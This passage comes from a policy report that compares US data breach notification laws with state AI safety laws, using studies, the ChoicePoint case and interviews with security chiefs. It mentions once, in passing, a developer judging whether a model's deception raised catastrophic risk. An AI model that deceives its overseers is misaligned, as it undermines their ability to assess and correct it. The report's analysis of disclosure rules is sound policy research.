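A difficulty for both studies is that researchers can count only the breaches that become known, and the laws make more of them known. Suppose companies in a state suffer 100 breaches a year, of which 40 become known. The state passes a law, security improves, and breaches fall to 80. If half of those become known because companies now have to disclose them, the public count stays at 40 and a researcher finds no effect. If three quarters become known, the count rises to 60 and the law appears to have caused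 breaches. Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft instead of breaches partly for this reason.

Vaaler and Greenwood recognise that extra reporting could hide a real fall in breaches. Their equation accounts for a nationwide rise in reporting, but not for a rise in one state caused by that state's own law. They also repeated the analysis without breaches reported through state attorneys general, and still found no effect. They consider it very unlikely that extra reporting would exactly cancel out a real fall in breaches, but their margins of error are wide enough that roughly cancelling it out could also hide it.

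The same bias makes the fall in Kim and colleagues' count more persuasive, since extra disclosure should have pushed the count up. The fall could still be misleading, because a company that must announce every breach it discovers has a reason to search less thoroughly, which would lower the count without improving security. An AI developer that has to publish its test results could respond similarly, by running fewer tests that might produce bad news.

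Breach notification laws also apply based on where customers live, so a Texas retailer with customers in California had to comply with California's law starting in 2003. A study that assigns the retailer's breaches to Texas treats it as unregulated until Texas passed its own law. If the retailer improved its security in 2003, the improvement appears in the comparison group and makes the laws look less effective. The database that Vaaler and Greenwood used starts in 2005, so they could not measure the effect of California's law.

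They doubt that effects across state lines matter much, because such effects should also have hidden the early fall in identity theft that they detected. But notices and security improvements spread differently. A company can limit its notices to residents of states that require them, and only the people who receive one know to cancel their cards. The same company may run one set of servers for the whole country, so securing them protects customers in every state. Comparing states can therefore detect the effect of notices on consumers fairly well, but is a poor way to detect the laws' effect on a national company's security.

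### Whether companies updated their software

Murciano-Goroff measured security work more directly. A web server's reply to a visitor usually includes the name and version of the software it runs. The Internet Archive, a non-profit that stores copies of web pages, had kept these replies, and Murciano-Goroff collected them for 213,810 companies. They show how old each company's server software was in a given month. New versions often fix security holes, so a company that updates late leaves known holes open for longer.

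Murciano-Goroff studied California's law using businesses with mainly local customers, such as restaurants, grocery shops and nursing homes, and left out the states that border California. A restaurant in Ohio is unlikely to hold Californians' data, so it makes a better comparison than a national retailer.

Among companies that used Apache, a free and very common server program, the law led Californian firms to run software that was about 2–3% newer. The average version was about a year and a half old, so the difference was 10 to 15 days. At firms with more than 250 employees, the software was about 7–8% newer, or roughly six weeks. Users of Microsoft's server software showed no detectable change, but their servers revealed only the major version, so the data would not have captured routine security updates.

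Of all the results on breach laws, this one bears most directly on safety practice. It measures something companies did, and a company could not improve its score by writing a better policy. The law also didn't affect which companies the researcher could observe, whereas it does when researchers count breaches. The version number was hidden in about a tenth of the observations, but the estimate changed little under different assumptions about those companies.

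The direction of Murciano-Goroff's result is believable, particularly because larger firms responded more, but the exact percentages deserve less trust. California was the only state with a law for most of the period, so any other change there at the same time, such as the recovery from the dot-com crash, could look like an effect of the law. With a single adopting state, the usual calculations also tend to understate the margin of error. A serious flaw in Apache made companies everywhere update in July 2002, so Murciano-Goroff relies on the period after that, which leaves at most a year of data from before the law took effect.

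Even if the percentages are right, the extra protection would be very small. Murciano-Goroff also estimated how the age of a company's software relates to its chance of being hacked. By that estimate, software that is 2–3% newer lowers the odds of a hack by less than 0.5%, and software that is 8% newer lowers them by about 1.4%. Vaaler and Greenwood could not have detected a change that small, so the two findings are compatible. Companies may also have done more in other areas of security.

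Murciano-Goroff cites work by Miller and Tucker, who found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states whose laws excused them from announcing the loss of encrypted data. Those laws rewarded a specific precaution, whereas the AI laws don't exempt developers from any duty for running a particular test.

### Whether disclosure costs a company customers

Bad press about a breach gives a company less reason to spend on security if its customers stay anyway. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) examines demand at stores of Home Depot, a US home improvement retailer, after the company disclosed a large breach, and finds no evidence that revenue fell. One retailer isn't enough to settle whether customers leave after a breach, because people who need timber may not think much about data security when they choose a shop. A company that sells password storage would probably lose far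 more revenue.

Investors seem to react only briefly to news of a breach. Romanosky and colleagues cite an earlier study in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, but the fall was short-lived. They also mention the retailer TJ Maxx, which reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, but whose quarterly profit was up 47% a year later.

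Breaches can be expensive even when customers stay. Vaaler and Greenwood report that estimates of what Target's 2013 breach cost the company range from $248 million to $2.2 billion, with a substantial share going to banks and other businesses in the card industry. They think notification laws made little difference to how soon those businesses found out about breaches. Companies also held more cash after the laws passed. This suggests that managers expected breaches to cost them more, but holding cash helps a company pay for a breach without making one less likely.

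The earlier example of a developer that promises an outside trial and considers skipping it assumed $20 million of reputational damage. Without that damage, the expected cost of skipping the trial falls from $2.1 million to $0.1 million when one state enforces, and from about $6.2 million to $0.8 million when three do. The trial costs $3 million, so running it would no longer be cheaper than skipping it, even with three states enforcing. AI developers probably depend more than a hardware shop does on the trust of their staff and business customers, but the evidence from retailers gives little reason to assume that the damage would be large.

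### Whether stricter or more consistent laws did more

The state breach laws differed in whom a company had to notify, what triggered the duty and whether victims could sue. Romanosky and colleagues classed a law as strict if it had a low threshold for notification, covered government bodies and data brokers as well as other businesses, and let people sue. Strict laws did no more to reduce identity theft than the others. Murciano-Goroff cites a study by Sullivan and Maniff in which laws that capped civil penalties, a lenient feature, did more to reduce identity theft.

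Kesari studied individual provisions, as did Vaaler and Greenwood. The table shows Vaaler and Greenwood's estimates converted to percentages, with the margin of error in brackets.

| Provision | Identity theft reports (Kesari) | Number of breaches (Vaaler and Greenwood) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify | Down about 3–5% | Down 4% (−24% to +21%) |
| Victims can sue | Down about 3–5% | Up 12% (−42% to +119%) |
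| Company must notify a state regulator | Down about 10% | Up 2% (−25% to +39%) |
| Unauthorised access alone triggers notice | – | Down 13% (−30% to +8%) |
| Duty extends to encrypted data | Down about 10% | – |
| No exception for low-risk breaches | Up about 5% | – |

None of the estimated effects on breaches differs significantly from zero, and the margins of error are too wide to show which provision worked best. Vaaler and Greenwood also found no fall in breaches from separate state laws on how companies must secure or dispose of data. Either those laws also failed to reduce breaches, or the breach records are too incomplete to show an effect.

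The identity theft estimates are more informative. A regulator that hears about a breach can investigate it and recover money for victims, which might reduce identity theft without making any company more secure. That would fit both columns. All three AI laws require incident reports to a state office, and Kesari's result suggests that such reports can help if the office acts on them. But states that added a duty to report breaches to a regulator may also have enforced their laws more actively in general, so the duty may not explain the whole effect.

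The last row gives reason to doubt that more disclosure is always better. People who receive notices about harmless breaches may stop reading them and miss a notice about a harmful one. The notices may also prompt more people to report identity theft, in which case theft rose less than the reports suggest.

Vaaler and Greenwood suggest that inconsistent standards help explain why the laws failed, and recommend a single federal law. A company with customers in three states might have to check three different triggers and send three kinds of notice. Customers also struggled to compare companies, since by mid-2021 only 19 of the 51 jurisdictions published an archive of breaches. When a breach at Volkswagen and Audi's American operations exposed data on more than three million people that year, several of those archives didn't include it, and Indiana's had only a single line about it.

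Vaaler and Greenwood did not test these arguments, though they are reasonable. Their equation includes whether a state had a law and what kind, but not how many conflicting laws a company faced. A check they ran for another purpose comes close to a test. They repeated the analysis without companies that had ever been in the S&P 500, assuming the remaining firms were more likely to operate in only a few states. If inconsistency had weakened the laws, they should have worked better for these firms, which would have faced fewer conflicting laws. The estimated reduction in breaches rose only from 4% to 5%, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. This counts slightly against the explanation that inconsistency weakened the laws, though many companies outside the S&P 500 also sell nationwide.

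For AI developers, the more important question is what a second or tenth law adds when a company already complies with the first. Romanosky and colleagues come closest to answering this. They tested whether a new law had less effect once many other states had one, and found no significant difference. But they measured identity theft, and each new law extends notices to another state's residents, whereas a national company needs to secure its servers only once. Murciano-Goroff's estimate for server software comes from California's law alone, before any other state had a law that could add to or conflict with it.

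## Whether companies followed the strictest breach law or the weakest

California had the only breach notification law until 2005, so a national company that lost data had to decide whether to notify customers in the other 49 states. The best-documented case is ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal records to insurers, employers and government agencies. Its breach prompted many other states to pass notification laws.

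### How California's law reached the whole country

*The ChoicePoint Dilemma* (Otto, Antón and Baumer, 2006) describes how thieves used stolen identities to get business licences, faxed copies to ChoicePoint and applied for accounts as debt collectors or cheque-cashing firms. ChoicePoint ran background checks on the names, but the applications passed because the names belonged to real people with clean records. The thieves opened 50 accounts and ran about 17,000 searches.

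Derek Smith, ChoicePoint's chief executive, told a U.S. House hearing in March 2005 that an employee had become suspicious of an application the previous September, and that the company had then alerted the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department. ChoicePoint said the lead investigator asked it to wait until January before telling consumers (Insurance Journal, *ChoicePoint Notifies 144,778 of Theft; Nigerian Perpetrator Sentenced to 16 Months*, 2005). The news broke on February 14. The thieves may have seen the records of about 145,000 people, but ChoicePoint at first notified only the 35,000 who lived in California (Pew Charitable Trusts, *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model*, 2005).

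No law required ChoicePoint to tell the other 110,000. On February 18, nineteen state attorneys general asked it to tell them anyway, according to the Arizona Attorney General (2004), whose press release misprints the year. One was from South Dakota, which had no breach law until 2018. Claims Journal (2007) reports that ChoicePoint did write to people across the country, using California's law as its guide.

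Accounts differ on whether ChoicePoint had to be pressed to notify people nationwide. Douglas Curling, the company's president, told the Senate in *Testimony of Douglas C. Curling* (2005) that it had notified them before anyone called on it to. Pew Charitable Trusts reported that ChoicePoint agreed only after the attorneys general pressed it, and the Los Angeles Times' *ChoicePoint CEO Had Denied Any Previous Breach of Database* (2005) also puts their demands first. Pew and the Times' version seems likelier, since the attorneys general would have had little reason to write if ChoicePoint had already announced that it would tell everyone.

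ChoicePoint could easily avoid sending letters to Ohio, and at first it did. Publicity changed that, because once Californians got their letters, people elsewhere wanted to know whether thieves had their records too. This differs somewhat from the mechanism Bradford described, in which a company applies one strict rule everywhere because it can't vary its conduct by market. AI incident reports would create much less public pressure, because the public won't see them.

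ChoicePoint was slower to look beyond the period California's law covered. Otto and colleagues note that it first investigated only transactions made after the law took effect. A similar fraud in 2002 had exposed at least 7,000 records and led to at least $1 million in fraudulent purchases, according to the Los Angeles Times, but drew no public attention at the time. ChoicePoint and a rival broker, LexisNexis, later admitted to the Senate that they had not told consumers about breaches before 2003, as InternetNews' *Data Brokers Step Into Senate Panel's Fire* reports.

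### Fifty similar laws

Twenty-two states passed breach laws in 2005, according to Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Significant Federal and State Legislative Activity* reported in July 2005 that most of the early laws followed California's text. The total had reached 36 by October 2006, according to Bingisser's *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* (2008). South Dakota and Alabama were the last states to pass breach laws, in March 2018.

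Each breach law defines personal data, specifies what kind of event triggers a notice, and sets some standard for how quickly the notice must go out, but the details differ from law to law.

| | Less demanding version | More demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | A name with a Social Security, driving licence or financial account number | North Dakota added dates of birth, mothers' maiden names and employee numbers in 2005; California now covers medical, biometric and genetic data |
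| What triggers notice | Alabama: only a breach reasonably likely to cause substantial harm | California: any unauthorised acquisition of the data |
| Deadline | "Without unreasonable delay" | A fixed limit, such as 30 days in California since 2026 |
| Encrypted data | Exempt, with nothing said about a stolen key | Exempt only if the thief did not also get the key |
| State regulator | No notice | Vermont: notice to the attorney general within 14 days |

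Some states went further than California from the start. North Dakota's longer list, for example, appears in an early survey of the laws from Consumer Reports (2013).

### One breach under three laws

An invented example shows how much of this a company can handle with a single procedure. Hackers copy a file of names and unencrypted Social Security numbers from an online shop, which discovers and confirms the theft on March 1. The file covers 3,000 people in California, 1,200 in Alabama and 200 in South Dakota. The California rules below come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California*, a summary current as of January 2026. The thresholds for the other two states come from Haynes Boone's *New Alabama and South Carolina Data Breach Laws*.

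| | California | Alabama | South Dakota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last day for letters to residents | March 31 (30 days) | April 15 (45 days) | April 30 (60 days) |
| Notice to attorney general | Yes, above 500 residents | Yes, above 1,000 residents | No, because only 200 residents are on the list |
| What the attorney general gets | A sample copy of the letter, within 15 days of the mailing | A summary of events, the number of residents, any free services on offer and a contact person | – |
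| Letters if harm is unlikely | Still due | Not due | Not due |

If the shop sends every letter by March 31, it meets all three deadlines with one investigation, one list of victims and one mailing. It can also send everyone a letter in California's format, which prescribes the title and headings such as "What Happened?". California requires a company that exposed Social Security numbers to offer affected residents at least a year of any appropriate identity theft service for free, and the shop would probably offer this to all 4,400 people. ChoicePoint gave every victim a year of credit monitoring in 2005, when no law required it.

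The reports to regulators are still separate. California requires a copy of the letter, Alabama requires a written account of the breach, and South Dakota requires no report unless the shop finds another 51 victims there. If some customers live in Vermont, the shop must notify that state's attorney general by March 15, before most companies would have mailed any letters.

If the shop had customers in Massachusetts, it could not send everyone the same letter. According to Kesari, California requires a general description of the breach, but Massachusetts forbids a company to tell residents how the breach occurred or how many people it involved. The laws do conflict, but the shop would need only a second version of the letter to comply with both.

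The harm test makes a larger difference. Suppose a former contractor, not a hacker, copied the file, then returned it and swore that nobody else had seen it. California's law still requires 3,000 letters. In Alabama and South Dakota, the shop may conclude that harm is unlikely and send none. A company can therefore follow the strictest law on timing and still skip notification in states that allow it.

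Some companies seem to have followed the strictest law and others the weakest. Bingisser reports that some took a "maximal compliance approach" and notified more people than they had to, while others notified too few, either to avoid embarrassment or because they never noticed the breach. Nobody knows how common each response was, because undisclosed breaches aren't counted.

Kesari cites a study by Jens Frankenreiter that found no evidence that American firms complying with the EU's data protection regulation in Europe had extended its stricter requirements to their US privacy policies. This weakens Dunne's comparison between AI developers and companies under the EU regulation, although companies can vary a privacy policy by country much more easily than a model.

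Kesari also suggests that breach laws may have had less effect in states that adopted them late, because national companies had already adjusted to the early laws. The idea is sensible, but the examples are weak. Kesari counts Texas, Florida and Arkansas as late adopters, though Davis Wright Tremaine lists all three among the states that had acted by July 2005.

### How the laws became stricter

States kept amending their breach laws. California prescribed a format for notices in 2016, then added biometric data to its definition of personal information in 2019 and genetic data in 2021. Other states, including Illinois in 2018 and Texas in 2020, began requiring companies to notify the attorney general.

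Scandals drove much of this legislation. After hackers took the data of nearly 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax in 2017, at least 29 states considered breach bills the following year, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Alabama Governor Signs Data Breach Notification Law* (2018). Bills in more than a dozen of those states set notification deadlines ranging from 48 hours to 60 days.

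California was no longer the leader by then. It kept its original wording, "the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", until legislators replaced it in 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Data breaches* (2025), the bill's author complained that people might not learn of a breach for months or even a year. Five other states already had a 30-day limit, according to Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements*, while thirty still had a standard like California's old one. So the strictest rule spread, but two decades after the first law most states had not adopted it.

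The 2025 bill also became milder before it passed. An early version gave companies 15 days from discovering a breach to notify the attorney general. Industry objected that this was often too short to establish even the basic facts, and that companies would report breaches that turned out not to qualify. In the final law, the 15 days start only when the company notifies residents.

Nearly all these changes concern what a company must disclose, to whom and by when. Alabama's law is an exception because it also requires "reasonable security measures", which a company must choose after considering factors such as risk assessments, checks on suppliers and reports to its board, according to ZwillGen's *Data Security*. Alabama was the last state to act, and it required more security than many earlier states, but its harm test let companies disclose less than California's law did.

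### Letting the company judge the harm

Unlike California, most states excuse a company from notifying people if it reasonably believes a breach is unlikely to hurt anyone. The argument for this exception is that people who get too many notices stop paying attention to them. Deborah Majoras, then chair of the FTC, told senators in 2005 that consumers would "become numb" if companies notified them of every breach, and Kesari's estimates give the argument some support.

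The company judges the risk from its own breach, and it has an interest in finding that risk low. TeachPrivacy, a site run by the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, made this objection to a federal bill that required notice only where there was "a significant risk of identity theft".

The ChoicePoint breach shows how much discretion such a test can leave. Smith told the House that law enforcement had found about 750 people whose identities someone had tried to misuse, about 0.5% of the 145,000. A company could have argued that the risk was significant for all 145,000, because criminals had deliberately bought their data, or for only those 750. ChoicePoint was also badly placed to judge the risk because, according to FTC court papers that Otto and colleagues cite, it kept no record of what its customers searched for.

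States have tried to limit this discretion. New Jersey excuses a company from notifying customers only if it establishes that misuse "is not reasonably possible", and requires it to keep the written finding for five years. Some states require a company to report its investigation to the attorney general even when it doesn't notify customers. In *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects*, Thaw proposes that any harm test should presume that notice is required, so a company in doubt would have to tell people.

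Kesari suggests that the exception could improve security, because a company that wants to use it must be able to investigate a breach, and the systems needed for that may also make its data safer. No study has measured whether this happens. An AI developer makes a similar judgement when it decides whether a model's deception has raised catastrophic risk enough to require a report.

### The federal bills

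Companies asked Congress for a single national rule almost as soon as states began to act. LexisNexis told the House in 2005 that a federal law should override state laws so that companies could notify people quickly and "not struggle with complying with multiple, potentially conflicting and inconsistent state laws". ChoicePoint also supported replacing the state laws with a national one. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California, who wanted to extend her state's approach to the whole country, agreed that differing standards made notification difficult.

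William Sorrell, Vermont's attorney general, urged the same senators to make a federal law "a floor and not a ceiling". Forty-four attorneys general made a similar request in a letter to Congress that year. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *47 State AGs Ask Congress to Preserve Their Authority* (2015) reports that eight federal bills were pending by July 2015, all but one of which would have overridden state laws and enforcement, and that 47 attorneys general wrote to Congress again.

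They objected mainly to what the national standard would contain. One of the 2015 bills would have excused companies from giving notice where there was "no reasonable risk of identity theft or financial harm", according to *Choicepoint*, a page by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. In California, this harm test would have replaced a duty to disclose every covered breach. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Healey Calls on Congress to Preserve States' Authority* says the office had told Congress the bill would set a vague standard and significantly weaken protection for the state's residents.

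Companies were right that state rules conflicted, as the California and Massachusetts letters show. But Congress could have fixed that by prescribing one form of letter and one place to send it, without requiring notice in fewer cases. LexisNexis asked for both a single rule and a "substantial risk of harm" test, and the test would have reduced the number of notices even if every state law had been identical.

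Congress never passed a general breach law. If it had passed one in 2005 that overrode state laws, states probably could not have later set fixed deadlines, required notice to regulators or extended their laws to genetic data.

### The exemption for encrypted data

California's breach law covered only unencrypted data from the beginning, and most states copied the exemption. A company that encrypts its customer files can lose them without telling anyone, so it has a reason to pay for encryption. According to Kesari, California legislators said in 2015 that the exemption was meant to create this incentive.

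Many early versions of the encryption exemption didn't say what happened if a thief took the key along with the data, which would make the encryption useless. California's statute also didn't clearly define encryption, according to the 2015 analysis, so a company could have claimed the exemption for a weak method. States gradually closed the gap on stolen keys. South Dakota's 2018 law treats encrypted data as breached if the key is also compromised, according to King & Spalding's *South Dakota and Alabama Last Two* (2018).

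States that closed this gap had one of the largest falls in identity theft reports that Kesari estimated. The clause may work well because engineers know what it requires and an investigator can check afterwards whether they did it. It also suits national companies, which would gain little from encrypting only their Californian records.

The weakness of exempting encrypted data from breach notification is that it rewards no other precaution. Encryption would not have stopped the ChoicePoint fraud, because the thieves were paying customers with valid passwords and the system would have decrypted the records for them. Similarly, an AI law that excused developers from some reporting if they ran a named test would probably get them to run it, but might draw effort away from risks the test doesn't cover.

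### Whether security changed too

Companies' procedures for giving notice converged much more clearly than their security did. The best evidence on security is again from ChoicePoint, which changed a great deal after the fraud. Otto and colleagues report that it:

- stopped accepting faxed business licences
- visited every new business customer before giving it access
- cut off or restricted many private investigators, debt collectors and cheque-cashing firms
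- masked part of the Social Security number for many customers
- went through 39 outside audits in 2005

By the middle of that year, ChoicePoint had turned away more than 200 would-be customers under the new rules. Otto and colleagues took the company's statements at face value, but several of the measures are specific enough that customers would have noticed if the company hadn't taken them. The researchers also compared versions of ChoicePoint's online privacy policy back to 2000 and found no significant change after the fraud began in 2003. The company's practice had therefore improved while its privacy policy stayed much the same, which is the reverse of symbolic compliance.

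The notification law was only partly responsible for ChoicePoint's changes. The company's 2006 settlement with the FTC required it to pay a $10 million penalty, put $5 million into a fund for victims, and get an outside security audit every two years for twenty years. The settlement mandated virtually all of the changes, according to Otto and colleagues. ChoicePoint had announced many of them in 2005, but the FTC was already investigating by then, so nobody can separate the effect of embarrassment from that of fear of the regulator. In 2007, a settlement with 44 attorneys general further tightened the company's screening of customers.

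California's law still mattered. A ChoicePoint executive conceded to Congress that consumers might never have heard of the breach without it, and TeachPrivacy doubts that the FTC could have reached its settlement without that disclosure. But while disclosure exposed the failure, the FTC punished it partly under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an older law that restricts who may receive credit data. Thaw likewise recommends making disclosure part of a wider set of security rules. The state AI laws have no independent testing standard to accompany disclosure.

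LexisNexis also made changes. After finding that intruders might have seen the records of about 32,000 people, it told the House that it would extend its stricter masking of Social Security numbers to a business it had recently bought. Both companies were answering to Congress after a public failure, so their cases are little evidence of how the thousands of companies that had not yet suffered a breach behaved. Those companies could see what had happened to ChoicePoint, but no regulator was asking what they had done in response.

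## What security officers say the laws did to their work

Most companies under the breach notification laws never had a scandal like ChoicePoint's, so what changed inside them is harder to see. In interviews, some of the people who ran security and privacy at these companies say the laws finally made their companies listen to them, while others say the work shifted to whatever the rules rewarded.

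### More authority for the security team

The Samuelson Clinic, a technology law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, released a study of the breach laws in late 2007. *CSO Perspective on Security Breach Notification Laws* (2007), a notice from TRUST, which helped fund the study, says the study combined a literature review with long interviews of chief information security officers, the executives responsible for protecting a company's systems and data. The study included only seven interviews, according to the summary the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (2007).

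The officers said the duty to notify gave them the power to introduce new access controls, auditing and encryption. It also made departments cooperate, because a company can't report a breach unless someone monitors who looks at its data. Here the reporting duty created protective work, an overlap that the basic multitask model leaves out.

Security officers also learned from breaches at other companies. Some sent their staff news reports of a breach along with its lessons, and some companies fixed a system after realising it had the same weakness. AI developers' staff will have less to learn from because other companies' incident reports won't be public.

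Seven people are too few to show how common any of this was, and security chiefs had reason to like a law that raised their standing. But they named specific controls, which is more convincing than saying only that security had become a priority.

A commenter on Schneier's post, who signed as a certified auditor, supported breach notices but opposed requiring companies to publish security reviews before anything has gone wrong. In the commenter's experience, companies that must publish reviews stop looking for problems to fix and hire reviewers who will give a clean opinion. This is one person's account, but it is relevant because AI transparency reports are much more like published reviews than breach notices.

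### A rush to encrypt

*The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) reports interviews with nine security chiefs in 2008 and 2009. One worked for a research university and the others for large organisations in computing, telecoms, finance, health care and pharmaceuticals. Each interview lasted about two hours, and the interviewers let the officers choose what to talk about. Five of the nine brought up breach notification laws as a major influence on their work.

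The notification laws had mostly influenced the use of encryption, which excused a company from notifying anyone. One large healthcare organisation encrypted 40,000 laptops very quickly. A security chief in health care told the interviewers that the team had been building the skills and tools to stop increasingly sophisticated network attacks, until the laws "essentially reversed the whole direction security was taking". Investment moved to encryption, with little thought about whether anybody still used the data.

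Thaw compares this to locking a bank's vault and leaving the back window open. Encrypting laptops did protect people, so the effort had moved into another kind of security rather than into paperwork. The change also made experts less important, because a senior manager can check whether a laptop is encrypted without asking them which threats matter most.

Two federal laws, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, also required healthcare and financial companies to assess their own risks, write a security programme to deal with them, and follow it. Security chiefs in these sectors valued being able to concentrate on the threats most relevant to their organisations. They had also helped to shape the rules, so their approval isn't surprising. Thaw also suggests, less flatteringly, that such rules give experts more influence because general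 managers can't judge for themselves what counts as "reasonable" security.

The vagueness could also leave a security chief who wanted more than the bare minimum unable to show that the law required it. Public enforcement cases helped a little. The security chief of a large technology company said the Federal Trade Commission's case against the owner of TJ Maxx had made it easier to rule out certain practices. But Thaw notes that the FTC's best-known cases involved such obvious failures that they set a very low standard. The same could happen under the AI laws. If the first company an attorney general sues has published no framework at all, the case will not help a tester elsewhere who wants money for a better biology trial.

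SB 53 is more like the security programme laws than a breach law, because the developer must follow a plan it writes itself. The big difference is that a hospital's plan had to meet general federal guidelines, while an AI developer has to meet only the standard it wrote.

### Whether a required security programme prevented breaches

Thaw also tried to measure the difference, using 2,107 publicly known American breaches from 2000 to 2010. Finance and health care, where most organisations already needed a security programme when the breach laws spread, accounted for 810 of them. The other 1,297 were in sectors that mostly had only the duty to notify. Reports rose in both groups until about the summer of 2008, as more organisations learned that they had to report. They then fell in both, nearly four times as fast in the sectors without a required programme.

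Oddly, Thaw takes this as evidence that the programmes worked. He assumes that all organisations had similar resources and reasons to reduce breaches, and that breaches can only be reduced so far. Organisations that were already good at security would have less to improve, so their breaches would fall more slowly. Thaw concludes that, at least in the short term, combining both kinds of law may be up to four times as effective as a notification law alone.

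The breach counts don't support that figure. A slow fall could also mean that hospitals and banks were doing less to improve. Group size matters too. If hospitals go from 20 breaches a month to 18 and shops go from 60 to 54, both have improved by a tenth, but the shops' count has fallen three times as fast. The fall in finance and health care was also too small to distinguish from chance. Thaw acknowledges that the ratio changes with the date chosen for the start of the decline, though the regulated sectors always show the slower fall.

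The interviews are better evidence that the two kinds of law worked differently, since the officers described their own decisions. The interviews can't show that one kind prevented more breaches than the other.

### Vague duties and privacy officers

*Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) makes a stronger case for vague duties. It draws on more than sixty interviews, mostly with the heads of privacy at large companies in the United States, Germany, France and Spain. The interviews, held between 2008 and 2012, usually lasted about two hours. Regulators, lawyers and other specialists had named the privacy officers as leaders in their field.

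American privacy officers said that specific statutes played a limited part in their work. The FTC enforced a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, and nobody could say exactly what that required, so companies hired people to work it out. One officer recalled the bosses saying that they wanted a wonderful privacy programme and that the officer should tell them what that meant. The officers sat in senior management and spent about half their time with outsiders such as regulators, campaigners and privacy officers at other firms. They also placed trained staff in business units to catch privacy problems during product design.

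German companies had similar arrangements for different reasons. The law required companies above a certain size to appoint an independent data protection officer, and works councils, which represent employees, also pressed companies on privacy. In France and Spain, regulators issued detailed registration and data-use rules, and privacy officers spent their time meeting them. Bamberger and Mulligan were puzzled that German officers were consistently confident they complied with the law, while French and Spanish officers often said that full compliance was sometimes impossible. A French officer who had worked in the other countries suggested this was because the Germans understood compliance as a process, while the French and Spanish relied more on formalities.

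American companies wrote internal rules, which some officers called "company law", to give consistent protection wherever they operated. This is a form of compliance convergence, and both statutes and customers' expectations shaped the rules. Bamberger and Mulligan also note that the United States and Germany each had several active privacy regulators. Their interviews can't show whether the number of regulators mattered, because the two countries differed from France and Spain in so many other ways.

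The vague rules worked alongside campaigners, the press, breach notification laws and the threat of litigation, which all gave American companies a reason to care what their privacy officers said. Bamberger and Mulligan doubt that a vague rule would achieve much without either strong outside groups or a real risk of being sued.

The researchers deliberately chose leading companies and warn that the results don't describe companies in general. The interviewees were also describing the value of their own jobs. In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) tested the account by interviewing American engineers, along with lawyers who write privacy notices. Few of the engineers remembered meeting a privacy professional one-to-one about their work. Many thought privacy meant encryption, or telling users what the company did with their data. The privacy officers' broader view often had not reached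 the people who designed the products. Waldman found that companies were better at building privacy into design after a regulator had intervened strongly against them.

These studies are not fully independent of one another. TRUST helped fund the 2007 study, Thaw's research, and Bamberger and Mulligan's. Burstein, Mulligan and Thaw's *Chief Security Officer Study* shows that Mulligan also helped plan a series of 10 to 15 interviews with security chiefs, of which Thaw describes nine. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but the three studies are weaker evidence together than three by unconnected researchers would be.

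### Hours spent on compliance

The most quoted evidence that rules take time away from security work comes from a 2023 consultation by the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office for cybersecurity policy. ONCD asked for examples of conflicting or duplicated cybersecurity rules. It received 86 responses, many from membership bodies, and the respondents together represented more than 15,000 organisations, according to Industrial Cyber's *ONCD summarizes cybersecurity RFI responses, cites harmonization and reciprocity issues across sectors*.

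The *Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization RFI Summary* (2024), from the US Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), reports that a council representing the financial sector said many of its security chiefs spent between 30% and more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance. Many respondents also told ONCD that complying with several sets of rules aimed at the same risk had led to a net cut in spending on their security programmes. An official at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the share of financial security chiefs' time spent on compliance at about 30–40%, the news site OODA Loop reports.

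These respondents wanted fewer overlapping rules, and they were answering a question about the harm such rules do. A trade body has little reason to mention a rule that made its members fix something. The figures cover only the chief's time, and a chief who spends half the week with regulators may have a team that spends almost no time with them. The figures also do not cover breach notification. ONCD's *Request for Information on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023) excluded views on incident reporting rules because another federal council was already dealing with them.

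A smaller set of interviews does cover incident reporting. Nate Low, a law student, spoke to more than a dozen security chiefs, lawyers, officials and other specialists in 2024 for CSIS's *Are Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Working?*. They mostly discussed a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that gives publicly traded companies four business days to disclose a serious cyber incident.

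Everyone agreed that boards were paying more attention. Three lawyers said more companies now hired specialists to run hours-long attack rehearsals at annual board meetings. Earlier rehearsals had been short or had not happened. But Low found no evidence yet that the rules had directly led companies to spend more on security itself.

Two of the security chiefs had very different experiences with the same rule. One used it to explain the company's security to the board and won a larger budget. The other was swamped with questions from auditors, lawyers, executives and the board, although the company had no significant incident that year. That chief's team spent a lot of time answering auditors' questions about even the smallest security notices. The rule had been in force for less than a year, so some of the questions may have come from people still learning how it worked.

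### Findings that nobody writes down

Disclosure rules and lawsuits can also leave a company with fewer useful records. In the United States, people who sue a company can demand its internal documents, but attorney–client privilege usually protects what a company and its lawyers say to each other to get or give legal advice. After a breach, companies therefore often call a lawyer first and have the lawyer hire the technical investigators, hoping a court will treat the investigators' findings as part of the legal work.

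Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods wrote in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (2022) that it wasn't entirely clear how far this changed investigations. They reached a firmer view in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). For that study they interviewed company security teams, breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and brokers, according to Baker (2022) in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*.

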